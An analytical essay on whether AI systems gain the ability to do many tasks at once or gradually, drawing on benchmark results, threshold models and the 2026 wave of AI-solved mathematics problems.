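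METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are thus improving sharply on tasks that a computer can check, but they do much worse on other parts of the same researchers' jobs.

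OpenAI's GDPval compares finished AI work with work that people produced in 44 occupations. That is closer to the MIT survey's standard of average-worker quality, which half the answers met, than to its standard of minimal acceptability. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects and is harder still. It appears to be the source of the statement in MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) that, as of April, AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

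So models that gave acceptable answers to well over half of the short written assignments could complete fewer than one in twenty freelance projects. The two groups of tasks have very different thresholds. But a client will reject a project if one essential part is bad, so the low score doesn't show that models lack most of the skills the projects require.

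## Could one missing skill hold back many tasks at once?

One missing skill could hold back many tasks at once if most of them needed it at about the same level and AI systems acquired it after everything else those tasks require. Writers on AI have proposed several such skills, including learning on the job, long-term memory and vision. Each improves in stages, and tasks need different amounts of it, so it seems less likely that many tasks would become possible at once, though learning on the job is still a serious candidate.

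Most tasks draw on several skills. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the ability level at which a system becomes good enough at skill $j$ for task $i$. The system can do the task only once it has met every requirement, so the task's threshold is the largest of these levels:

$$\theta_i = \max_j \theta_{ij}$$

Suppose an AI becomes fluent in English at level 20, learns law at 35 and medicine at 50, and can remember past interactions at 70. Drafting a contract for an old client requires English, law and memory of past dealings, while planning a patient's treatment requires English, medicine and memory of past visits. Both tasks have a threshold of 70 because both need memory, the last skill the AI gains.

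Now suppose that when the missing skill arrives, the other skills already suffice for 60% of all tasks. If every task needs the same level of the missing skill, that 60% flips at once, and the other 40% follow as the remaining skills improve. But tasks may need different levels of it. If those levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and releases are half an order apart, one release can meet the requirement for at most 20% of tasks. Only 60% of those are otherwise ready, so at most about 12% of all tasks flip. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the figure is 47%. (Both figures hold the other skills fixed. If they improve too, the release adds somewhat more.)

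More generally, let $G(c)$ be the share of tasks for which the other skills suffice at ability $c$, and $H(c)$ the share for which the missing skill does. If the two kinds of requirement are unrelated across tasks, then

$$A(c) = G(c)\,H(c), \qquad \frac{dA}{dc} = G\,\frac{dH}{dc} + H\,\frac{dG}{dc}$$

The first term on the right represents the backlog clearing. It is large when $G$ is already high and $H$ rises steeply, so timing matters as well as spread. If a skill arrives when the other skills suffice for only a tenth of tasks, it can unlock at most that tenth, even if every task needs it. The longer the other skills improve before the missing one arrives, the bigger the jump can be.

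### Learning on the job

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that one such bottleneck is language models' inability to retain what they learn on the job. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get them to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at work that ought to suit them. A model would begin to make good suggestions after he had corrected a few paragraphs, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He guessed that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and that solving the problem would bring a "huge discontinuity" in the models' value. Copies of one model could also pool what they learned, so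 a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy.

His later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), strengthens the argument with an example. A biologist told him that her work involved judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees, but says nobody will build a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small job. On this view, existing methods could master a very large number of tasks, but all of them lack an easy way to learn the details.

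If Patel is right, the past spread of thresholds may be a poor guide to the future. Developers currently pay for practice environments that teach models one skill after another, such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel, so models gain these skills at different times. A system that picked up skills by itself would no longer depend on the order in which developers paid for training.

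Yet Patel expects on-the-job learning to improve gradually. In June 2025 he predicted that companies would release a broken early version first, and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In December he compared the problem to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that this could be powerful, and developers have been improving it since. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, with rivals copying each advance.

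Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that AI already learns roughly as people do, but less well. Models are worse at judging whether they have done something well, he said, and they learn less from each experience. Both are matters of degree and are improving. He also thought that other weaknesses held back most useful tasks. In programming, for instance, models of that time usually failed because they were confused or bad at working independently.

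In his reply, Greenblatt also estimates how large the jump would be if human-level learning arrived all at once. He puts the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. A system that learned as efficiently as a person from the same amount of computation could fit about 3,000 lifetimes of learning into one run, and would be far better than people almost immediately. He infers that for some time AI will either learn less from each example than people do or use much more computation on it. He expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners.

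The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old knowledge as they gain new knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two workarounds. Developers can mix old training data with the new, or freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights on top. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said in a discussion Patel held in September 2026 that models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, according to Zhang Yaqi's summary in *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"). Reinforcement learning disturbs models less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

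O'Neill, who trains models for a living, also said that during reinforcement learning the success rate on a single task can leap from 0.5% to 90%, while the average over dozens of tasks rises steadily. This is the threshold-spread argument, that the total rises smoothly because different tasks are mastered at different points. But it describes the current way of teaching skills, which Patel expects to change.

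The change may come in steps. O'Neill described how the makers of one programming model, Cursor's Composer, evaluate it every five hours and release the new version if it has improved. He and the two other guests expected the usual gap between releases to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, at which point the problem would really be solved. That would make the gap about 2,000 times shorter. Quarterly updates could be enough for an assistant whose work changes with the seasons, but not for one that has to improve with each day's corrections. The gap between updates is only a rough measure of the skill, because frequent updates don't help if the model forgets.

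In June 2026, Patel still described this skill as a future breakthrough in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Five months later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) observed that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but still couldn't be his video editor. The missing skill still holds back the editing job, but some extremely hard tasks evidently never needed it.

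Patel did change his forecast that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI that automates AI research would compress many years of progress into one. Such a rapid rise in ability over time would look sudden whether or not task thresholds cluster.

### The parts of a remote worker

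Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that models were more intelligent than they were useful because they lacked some basic abilities and background knowledge. He called supplying these "unhobbling". A model needed the background a new employee picks up in the first weeks, the ability to work on a problem for a long time, and the ability to use a computer. With all three, a chatbot would become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could hire like a person. Aschenbrenner thought the economic value of AI might then jump, since companies would find such a worker much easier to adopt than earlier, weaker models, which took a lot of work to integrate.

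In the several-skills model, AI becomes able to do a job that requires all the missing skills only when it gains the last one. If every office job required all of them, AI would become able to do every office job at once. Google DeepMind's safety plan discusses the extreme version, a single step from chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. Shah and colleagues think they would very likely fail to foresee some major problem in that case.

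The parts have come one at a time. Models that reason at length appeared in September 2024, and agents now work for hours or days. Computer use has lagged well behind programming, as METR's time horizons show, but this didn't hold programming back, because an agent can write and run code through text commands. Patel says that something like an employee's background knowledge is still missing.

"Using a computer" has also turned out to be more than one skill. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. The models' clicks and drags always landed where they were meant to, and only 7.4% of failures came from mistakes in interacting with the screen, such as acting before an important frame appeared. Misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of failures, with misjudged depth the leading cause for every model. Gemini 4 Argon failed 56 more attempts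 than GPT-6 Astra (153 of 375 versus 97), and perception errors account for 39 of those 56.

Such figures make perception look like a bottleneck, but they also put an upper limit on the gain from fixing it. If 57% of GPT-6 Astra's own failures were errors of perception, perfect perception would raise its success rate from 74% to at most 89%. The true gain would probably be smaller, since a model that reads the picture correctly can still reason badly about it.

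### Memory and eyesight

A missing skill could lower an AI system's total score by only that skill's share, or it could hold down the whole score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes the first approach. It scores systems from 0 to 100% on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. One of these is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, so a system that lacks it entirely loses only ten points. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system that retains nothing between sessions is hardly generally intelligent, whatever its other scores.

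*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on every part of memory storage, and considers overall scores in which strengths elsewhere can't make up for such a gap. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ scores together and takes the $n$-th root. If a system scores 80 on nine abilities and 0 on memory, its ordinary average is 72 and its geometric mean is 0. Raising the memory score to 5 increases the average to 72.5 and the geometric mean to about 61.

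That leap comes from the formula. The ordinary average assumes that each ability is useful without the others, while the geometric mean assumes that none is useful without all the rest. Real work lies somewhere in between. In the MIT survey, workers accepted about 60% of the answers, so many written tasks didn't need a lasting memory. But the assignments were self-contained, so the survey would miss even a large backlog of work that depends on remembering what happened last month.

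Models can also partly make up for a lack of memory. Reynolds notes that they imitate it by using long prompts and searching through stored documents. He calls this faking, which may be fair as a judgment about intelligence. The distinction matters less when counting the tasks a system can do, because a system that looks up a client's address every time can post the letter as well as one that remembers it. The imitation works for facts that someone can write down and search for, but less well for the kind of taste Patel wants his editor to acquire.

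In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text.

However, a weakness can cause most errors and still affect few tasks. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. If 73% of their errors were visual, eliminating those errors would add about two percentage points. The questions were also chosen to be hard for machines. Kelly and colleagues built them from starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Reviewers had also judged that a model's failure on each starting question would look absurd. Each starting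 question tested only one skill, so the exam can identify weak skills but can't measure how much other work they hold back.

Eyesight also involves many skills. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21 groups of abilities, from reading text in images to visual tracking, and finds that models are consistently weak at some tasks that people do easily. However, *FlowBench* (2026) finds that the best models beat people on some questions about real scenes. GPT-6 Astra was right 94% of the time on questions such as which object is closer, compared with 87% for people, and 86% of the time on what lies within a set distance, compared with 71% for people. (People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.) Yet GPT-6 Astra was among the models that misjudged depth in the screen puzzles. A release that fixed one of these weaknesses might not fix the others.

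### What happens when a bottleneck gives way?

Even a single well-defined skill can have a wide range of requirements. Suppose a job involves reading $n$ numbers off a screen, that a mistake in any of them spoils the result, and that the system misreads each one with probability $e$. It succeeds with probability $(1-e)^n$, which passes one half when

$$e \approx \frac{0.69}{n}$$

A form with 10 numbers needs an error rate below about 7%, one with 100 numbers below 0.7%, and one with 1,000 below 0.07%. The same skill limits all three, but the error rates they require differ by up to a factor of 100. If all the forms had about 100 numbers, they would go from failure to success at nearly the same time.

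This reply depends on the work being varied. It seems strongest for reliability, because long and short jobs differ so much in how reliable a system must be, and weaker for a skill that a system either has or lacks. Patel's reasons for expecting early versions of on-the-job learning to be broken suggest that it isn't such a skill, though this is still a forecast.

People can also easily overestimate how many tasks lack only one skill. Patel says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. He had seen general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each as the last obstacle, but AI overcame all three without automating that much work. He expects that by 2030 continual learning will have improved a lot and he will be naming other skills that AI still lacks. In the example above, 60% of tasks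 lacked only one skill. Nobody has measured that share for any of the proposed bottlenecks, and Patel's record suggests that observers tend to guess too high. One person's account of his past expectations is weak evidence, but his point seems right, because the next missing skill is hard to see while the current one causes failure first.

A company can also put a person where the machine is weak. AI Impacts makes this point in reply to the "uneven skills" argument, that by the time a machine can do a whole job, it will already be far better than people at parts of it. For example, self-driving cars won't cause a leap in navigation, because human drivers already use computers to find their way. Where people can't fill the gap, gaining the missing skill could take AI from being unable to do many tasks to doing them better than anyone. AI Impacts adds that similar jumps should then happen whenever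 one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. It would reconsider if it had missed a trend of such jumps, perhaps because they look like the first entry on a new scale.

How well a workaround works depends on whether a person can easily supply what the model lacks. If someone replaces a screenshot with a table of figures, the model's poor vision hardly matters. But someone who has learned a job over six months can't easily hand that experience over, as in the saxophone story. So workarounds should do more to smooth the jump in total capability from better vision than the jump from learning on the job.

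Another reason to expect gradual change is economic. AI Impacts considers "payoff thresholds", levels of performance at which a technology suddenly becomes much more useful, as when boats get just good enough to reach the next island. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fired them slightly faster than 500 would be a hundred times as useful. A manufacturer would then gladly spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Bullet speed would jump, but because the price would rise too, value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts acknowledges that this argument is theoretical and has had little testing. It cites nuclear weapons, which were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously per dollar.

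Applied to AI, the argument is that developers will attack a valuable bottleneck early and at great expense, and that the first systems to get past it will be expensive to use, so employers would at first use them only for the most valuable tasks. But the argument explicitly allows a jump in what the technology *can* do, which is what the share of tasks a system can do measures. It therefore bears more on the economic value of AI than on how task thresholds are spread. It also assumes that spending brings the threshold closer. If the missing ingredient is an idea that nobody has had, a larger budget may not produce a slightly worse version of it any sooner. And each gun costs money to make, whereas the cost of discovering how to train a model falls mostly on whoever does it first.

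### Does one common factor mean one threshold?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Statisticians use *factor analysis* to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found strong evidence of one general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading.

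Even if a single ability lies behind every task, different tasks may require different levels of it, so they won't necessarily all become possible at once. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 80% and 95% on school arithmetic, and 5%, 15% and 30% on university physics. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98, so a single factor explains them almost perfectly. Yet the third model has nearly mastered arithmetic and still gets most of the physics wrong. A correlation measures how closely scores rise together, but finding the thresholds requires knowing how high each score is.

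A strong common factor does matter if ability itself jumps, because a training method that suddenly raised that factor by a large amount would push the system past many thresholds in many fields. If the factors were separate and unrelated, the same method might improve only one field.

A more important limitation here is that factor analysis works only on differences between models. If every model completely lacks a skill, they all score zero on it, and a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part of memory storage, so no analysis of those scores could find a memory factor. If a missing skill holds back every existing system, this method can't detect it until some system begins to acquire it. The studies therefore can't confirm or rule out a universal bottleneck.

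### Thresholds that move one another

So far we have assumed that each task has a fixed threshold and that mastering one task has no effect on the others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can change when one threshold being crossed affects the rest. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person will join once a certain number of others have joined. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot without encouragement, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

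If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Changing one person's threshold is enough to prevent the riot.

The thresholds in the first crowd are spread as evenly as possible, with no two people sharing one. This doesn't stop the riot from growing, because each person who joins brings the rest closer to joining. Granovetter also considered crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four people end up rioting when the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone does when it is 13, because the wider spread includes enough people willing to join early.

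Tasks can affect one another in a similar way. An AI system that can write good software can build tools that make other tasks easier, and one that can do AI research can improve its successors. To see how strong the effect must be, suppose that being able to do all tasks would be worth $k$ orders of magnitude of extra ability, and being able to do half of them would be worth half as much. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds and $f$ its density, then

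$$A = F(c + kA), \qquad \frac{dA}{dc} = \frac{f}{1 - kf}$$

When $kf$ is 0.5, the total rises twice as fast as it would without the feedback. The slope grows without limit as $kf$ approaches 1, and when $kf$ exceeds 1, the total jumps even though no two tasks share a threshold.

The density in the middle of a bell curve is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, so a jump requires $k$ to be at least about 2.5 times the spread. With a spread of 0.5, feedback of 1.25 orders of magnitude is enough. With the spread of about 1.3 that Tom Davidson's best guess implies, it takes about 3.3, which means that mastering all the tasks would have to be equivalent to a 2,000-fold increase in effective compute. The formula gives the level at which the total settles, not how long it takes to get there. Unlike rioters, who can respond in seconds, an AI system that improves its successor has to wait for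 the successor to be trained.

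## Where have many tasks become possible at nearly the same time?

The strongest cases are in mathematics. AI systems resolved about a third of the best-known open problems during six months of 2026. In September, one model solved nearly all of a test on which the best score fourteen months earlier was about 5%. AI also took over a noticeable part of programming and AI research within months. Some of this bunching comes from the way people draw up lists of hard problems, and AI progressed much more slowly in many other kinds of work.

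A burst of successes can have three causes. The total rises at a rate equal to the density of thresholds multiplied by the growth rate of ability, so many thresholds may lie close together, or ability may be growing quickly across widely spread thresholds. The third possibility is that people tried harder or used AI more, and discovered in one month what it could already do. If effort explains the burst, older models should manage the same tasks on the same budget. If ability rose sharply, results on unrelated tasks should rise sharply too. Closely packed thresholds would produce a large gain on one set of tasks while progress on others continued as before.

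### The famous problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* puts the half-life of a notable conjecture at about 100 years, so a list of 100 should lose one problem every year and a half. The 2026 pace was about ninety times that. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate, but they would have to be enormous to close the gap.

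djbinder found no support for the idea that AI had learned one trick, such as searching for counterexamples, that could have let it solve many problems at nearly the same time. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives nearly the same share, 21%, for the results on 372 problems that OpenAI published on a single day in October. Those results came from most broad areas of mathematics.

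OpenAI also disclosed that its model had tried about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, the company counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. So the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

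But the AI attempted 4,000 problems, more than any mathematician could, and this limits what we can infer from the release date. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that researchers don't systematically compare different models on the same problems, so nobody knows when AI first became able to prove these results. Models several months older may have been able to prove some of the 372. If so, working through a long list in one go and publishing the results together would make abilities that emerged at different times seem to have emerged at once.

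Solving one problem can also lower the threshold for solving others, much as each person who joins Granovetter's riot can lead others to join. One paper in the October release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. Four other papers in the release cite it. Another paper, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two further results from the same release.

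The zeta function also gives a small example of thresholds that were further apart than experts expected. The mathematician Frank Calegari said that no one had imagined proving the October result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the remaining zeros on the centre line of the strip. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis on November 20, about six weeks after the release.

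### The same problems for every model

Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test that separates effort from ability better than any list of announcements. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which 652 were open in August 2026. Bloom picked 68 that he considered significant and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. An answer counted only if it was a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

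Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

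Another 172 attempts at the other 63 problems solved none of them, and most of the list remained out of reach. In all, Epoch AI spent over $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the original run, for only three more solutions. Problems 74 and 126 look like real threshold crossings, since Astra solved them every time and the earlier models failed, though each earlier model had only one try.

The test understates what AI can do in mathematics, because it requires a finished Lean proof. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines long in Lean. The October results also came from an unreleased model whose general ability might have been well ahead of Astra's, so a leap in ability may partly explain the wave.

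A separate count suggests that less famous problems were solved earlier and at an uneven pace over a longer period, rather than in a sudden burst. *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows that 177 existing problems were marked as resolved in a public database between September 2025 and mid-October 2026. The number in each full month ranged from 3 to 28 with no upward trend, with 94 marked by the end of February and 83 afterwards. The count is a rough guide, because the dates are those of database updates and people solved some of the problems without AI.

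Scores on problems with known answers also rose in moderate steps. First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten such problems from mathematical research, with solutions of at most 12 pages each. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, two more than OpenAI's model solved in the previous batch. ProofCouncil, a system that builds on Astra and uses much more computation, solved nine, also two more than before. It cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone, so spending about fifty times as much brought two more correct answers.

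The mathematical wave most likely happened because AI's mathematical ability rose quickly into a range where many famous problems have fairly similar thresholds, and companies then tried thousands of problems at once. Effort alone is a poor explanation. But the thresholds did differ, since two-thirds of djbinder's top 100 and more than nine-tenths of OpenAI's 4,000 problems remained unsolved.

### Two tests that filled up

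FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems written by experts. Its hardest part, Tier 4, initially had 50 problems, 48 of them private. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

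*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan and colleagues, covers many fields besides mathematics. The best score in early 2025 was 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

If thresholds follow a bell curve, we can use these gains to estimate how widely the thresholds are spread in time. On Tier 4, models went from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. That is a rise of 3.6 standard deviations, so one standard deviation corresponds to about four months of progress. The same calculation gives about eleven months for Humanity's Last Exam and 4.4 years for the written tasks in the MIT survey.

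Faster growth in ability can explain only a small part of that difference. Judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, models may have improved about twice as fast during those 14 months as during much of the survey's period, but the Tier 4 spread is about thirteen times narrower than the survey's. Noise in the workers' ratings accounts for some of the rest, but most of it probably comes from the test problems, whose thresholds seem to be much closer together than those of ordinary written work.

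Changes to the tests exaggerate the jump somewhat. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the number of tokens a model could use per problem tenfold because models kept running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If no model could have received credit for any of those 19 problems, the highest possible score on the old private set would have been 29 out of 48. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would then have been 62% of the sound problems, compared with 38% of all 48. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much faulty problems can hide steady progress and make the end of the climb look steeper.

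Repeated attempts don't explain the whole rise. A second run took GPT-5 Pro from 13% to 17%. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and reached the conclusion that gives its report its title, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

OpenAI's models might also have had an unfair advantage, because the company paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI, and only 25% of the others. This is evidence against an unfair advantage for that model, but it can't settle the question for Astra.

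The software around a model can matter as much as a new release. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model works out the rules of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to carry forward, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Anyone who compared an old model in the first set-up with a new one in the second would mistake much of this difference for a gain in ability.

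### How choosing hard problems bunches their thresholds

Both tests consist of problems selected for being difficult. Phan and colleagues kept questions for Humanity's Last Exam only if leading models had failed them. A list of famous open problems includes only those that mathematicians have not been able to solve. This selection removes the tasks with low thresholds, so the remaining thresholds span a narrower range.

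How much narrower follows from a standard formula, on the assumption that the thresholds originally formed a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose a filter keeps only the tasks whose thresholds are more than $a$ standard deviations above the mean. The remaining standard deviation is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + a\lambda - \lambda^2}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

where φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$ and Φ(a) is the share of it below $a$.

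| Where the filter cuts | Share of tasks that survive | Remaining spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the mean | 50% | 0.60σ |
| 1σ above | 16% | 0.45σ |
| 2σ above | 2.3% | 0.34σ |
| 3σ above | 0.1% | 0.27σ |

With a cut at two standard deviations, about a third of the original spread remains, and the surviving thresholds are most crowded just above the cut. Suppose that σ is two orders of magnitude of effective compute and that each release adds half an order. A model that has just reached the cut can do none of the tasks on the list. The next release can do 46% of them, and the one after that adds 26%. Yet that first jump covers only about 1% of all tasks. We should therefore expect a dramatic jump on a list of hard problems even when thresholds in general are widely spread.

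This follows from an assumed curve, and the assumption matters most in the tail, where data are scarcest. A logistic curve resembles a bell curve in the middle but has thicker tails. After the same cut, it would keep about 55% of its original spread.

The calculation applies most directly to a test that keeps questions because AI models got them wrong. Open problems are mostly ones that people have failed to solve, and a problem that is hard for people may be easy for AI. If the two kinds of difficulty had a correlation of 0.5, keeping only problems at least two standard deviations above average in human difficulty would leave 88% of the spread in AI thresholds. Selection therefore better explains the rise on Humanity's Last Exam than the wave of solved conjectures.

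When test makers filter out questions that a model answers correctly, luck makes the first scores on the test too low. A question that the model gets right half the time has an even chance of staying in after one trial, so later models may seem to master questions that the earlier model could already answer some of the time.

Finally, test questions can't be far beyond human ability, because somebody has to know the answer. Some open problems may be far harder than anything yet solved. This difference may be why models could nearly complete Tier 4 but solved only a few of Bloom's 68 problems.

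### Research and programming

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. If we treat this share like a test score, its rise implies a threshold spread of less than four months of progress, about as narrow as on Tier 4.

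But the estimate measures what Claude did, which may differ from what it could do. Some of the rise could come from staff handing over work that an earlier model might already have managed. The word "led" also creates a cut-off. If it means doing most of the thinking on a project, a small increase in Claude's contribution to each project could push many of them past the cut-off at the same time.

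Anthropic's other measures moved more slowly or at different times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, in which Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. AI systems had mastered one of the simpler parts of research earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success at rerunning the code and data of published papers rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026, the same month as the 26% figure, Anthropic still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

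These results are consistent if leading a project requires many good decisions in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs ten good decisions, and that each decision is good as often as Claude matched the researcher. The chance that all ten are good would have been 0.1% in November and 1.2% in April, about ten times as high. A modest improvement in one skill can make many projects of similar length possible within a short time, as with the forms whose numbers must all be read correctly.

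Many programmers date a similar change to around November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. They say that coding agents had needed so much correction that they were often not worth using, but could do much of the job afterwards. Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, more than doubled from late 2025.

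Measures of ability show no matching jump. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 did only five percentage points better than GPT-5. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, found that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. That rise is modest, but progress may have been faster if many new users brought simpler work.

Wider use seems to be the main explanation here, along with a practical threshold that many tasks share. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. Using the agent saves time on average only if it succeeds more than half the time. If its success rate on many such jobs rises from 45% to 55%, they all become worth delegating at the same time, though the agent has improved only a little at each.

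### What didn't move at the same time

In 2026, the models that did best in mathematics were not equally far ahead in other fields, as they should have been if AI had crossed the thresholds for all kinds of work at nearly the same time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on the Epoch Capabilities Index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the gap between Astra's two scores is about five months of progress.

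Astra's results on other tests were just as uneven. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model nearly completes Tier 4 but, in the same tables, ranks last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

Even within mathematics, some parts of the work lagged. First Proof's reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. A third of the answers from ProofCouncil, the best system, received negative average scores, mostly because they were poorly explained. Finding a proof and explaining it well evidently have different thresholds.

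The contrast is greater outside mathematics. AI still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in April 2026, though that result predates the autumn's models and may be out of date. AI was still weak at video editing and visual perception in November, the month the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

So many tasks did become possible at nearly the same time in 2026, but only in some areas. The effect was strongest for problems that can be stated on a page and have answers that a computer or an expert can check. Research mathematics is also a tiny part of paid work, so even solving all of its open problems would barely change a measure of total capability weighted by earnings.

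However, the slow areas don't show that the remaining thresholds are widely spread. Someone who thinks AI can't do most jobs until it can learn on the job would expect much the same pattern, with rapid gains on self-contained problems and little progress elsewhere until then. If the remaining thresholds are widely spread, the slow areas should improve at different times, but if these areas share a bottleneck, many of them should improve together.

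## Does a smooth rise in tasks done mean a smooth rise in effects?
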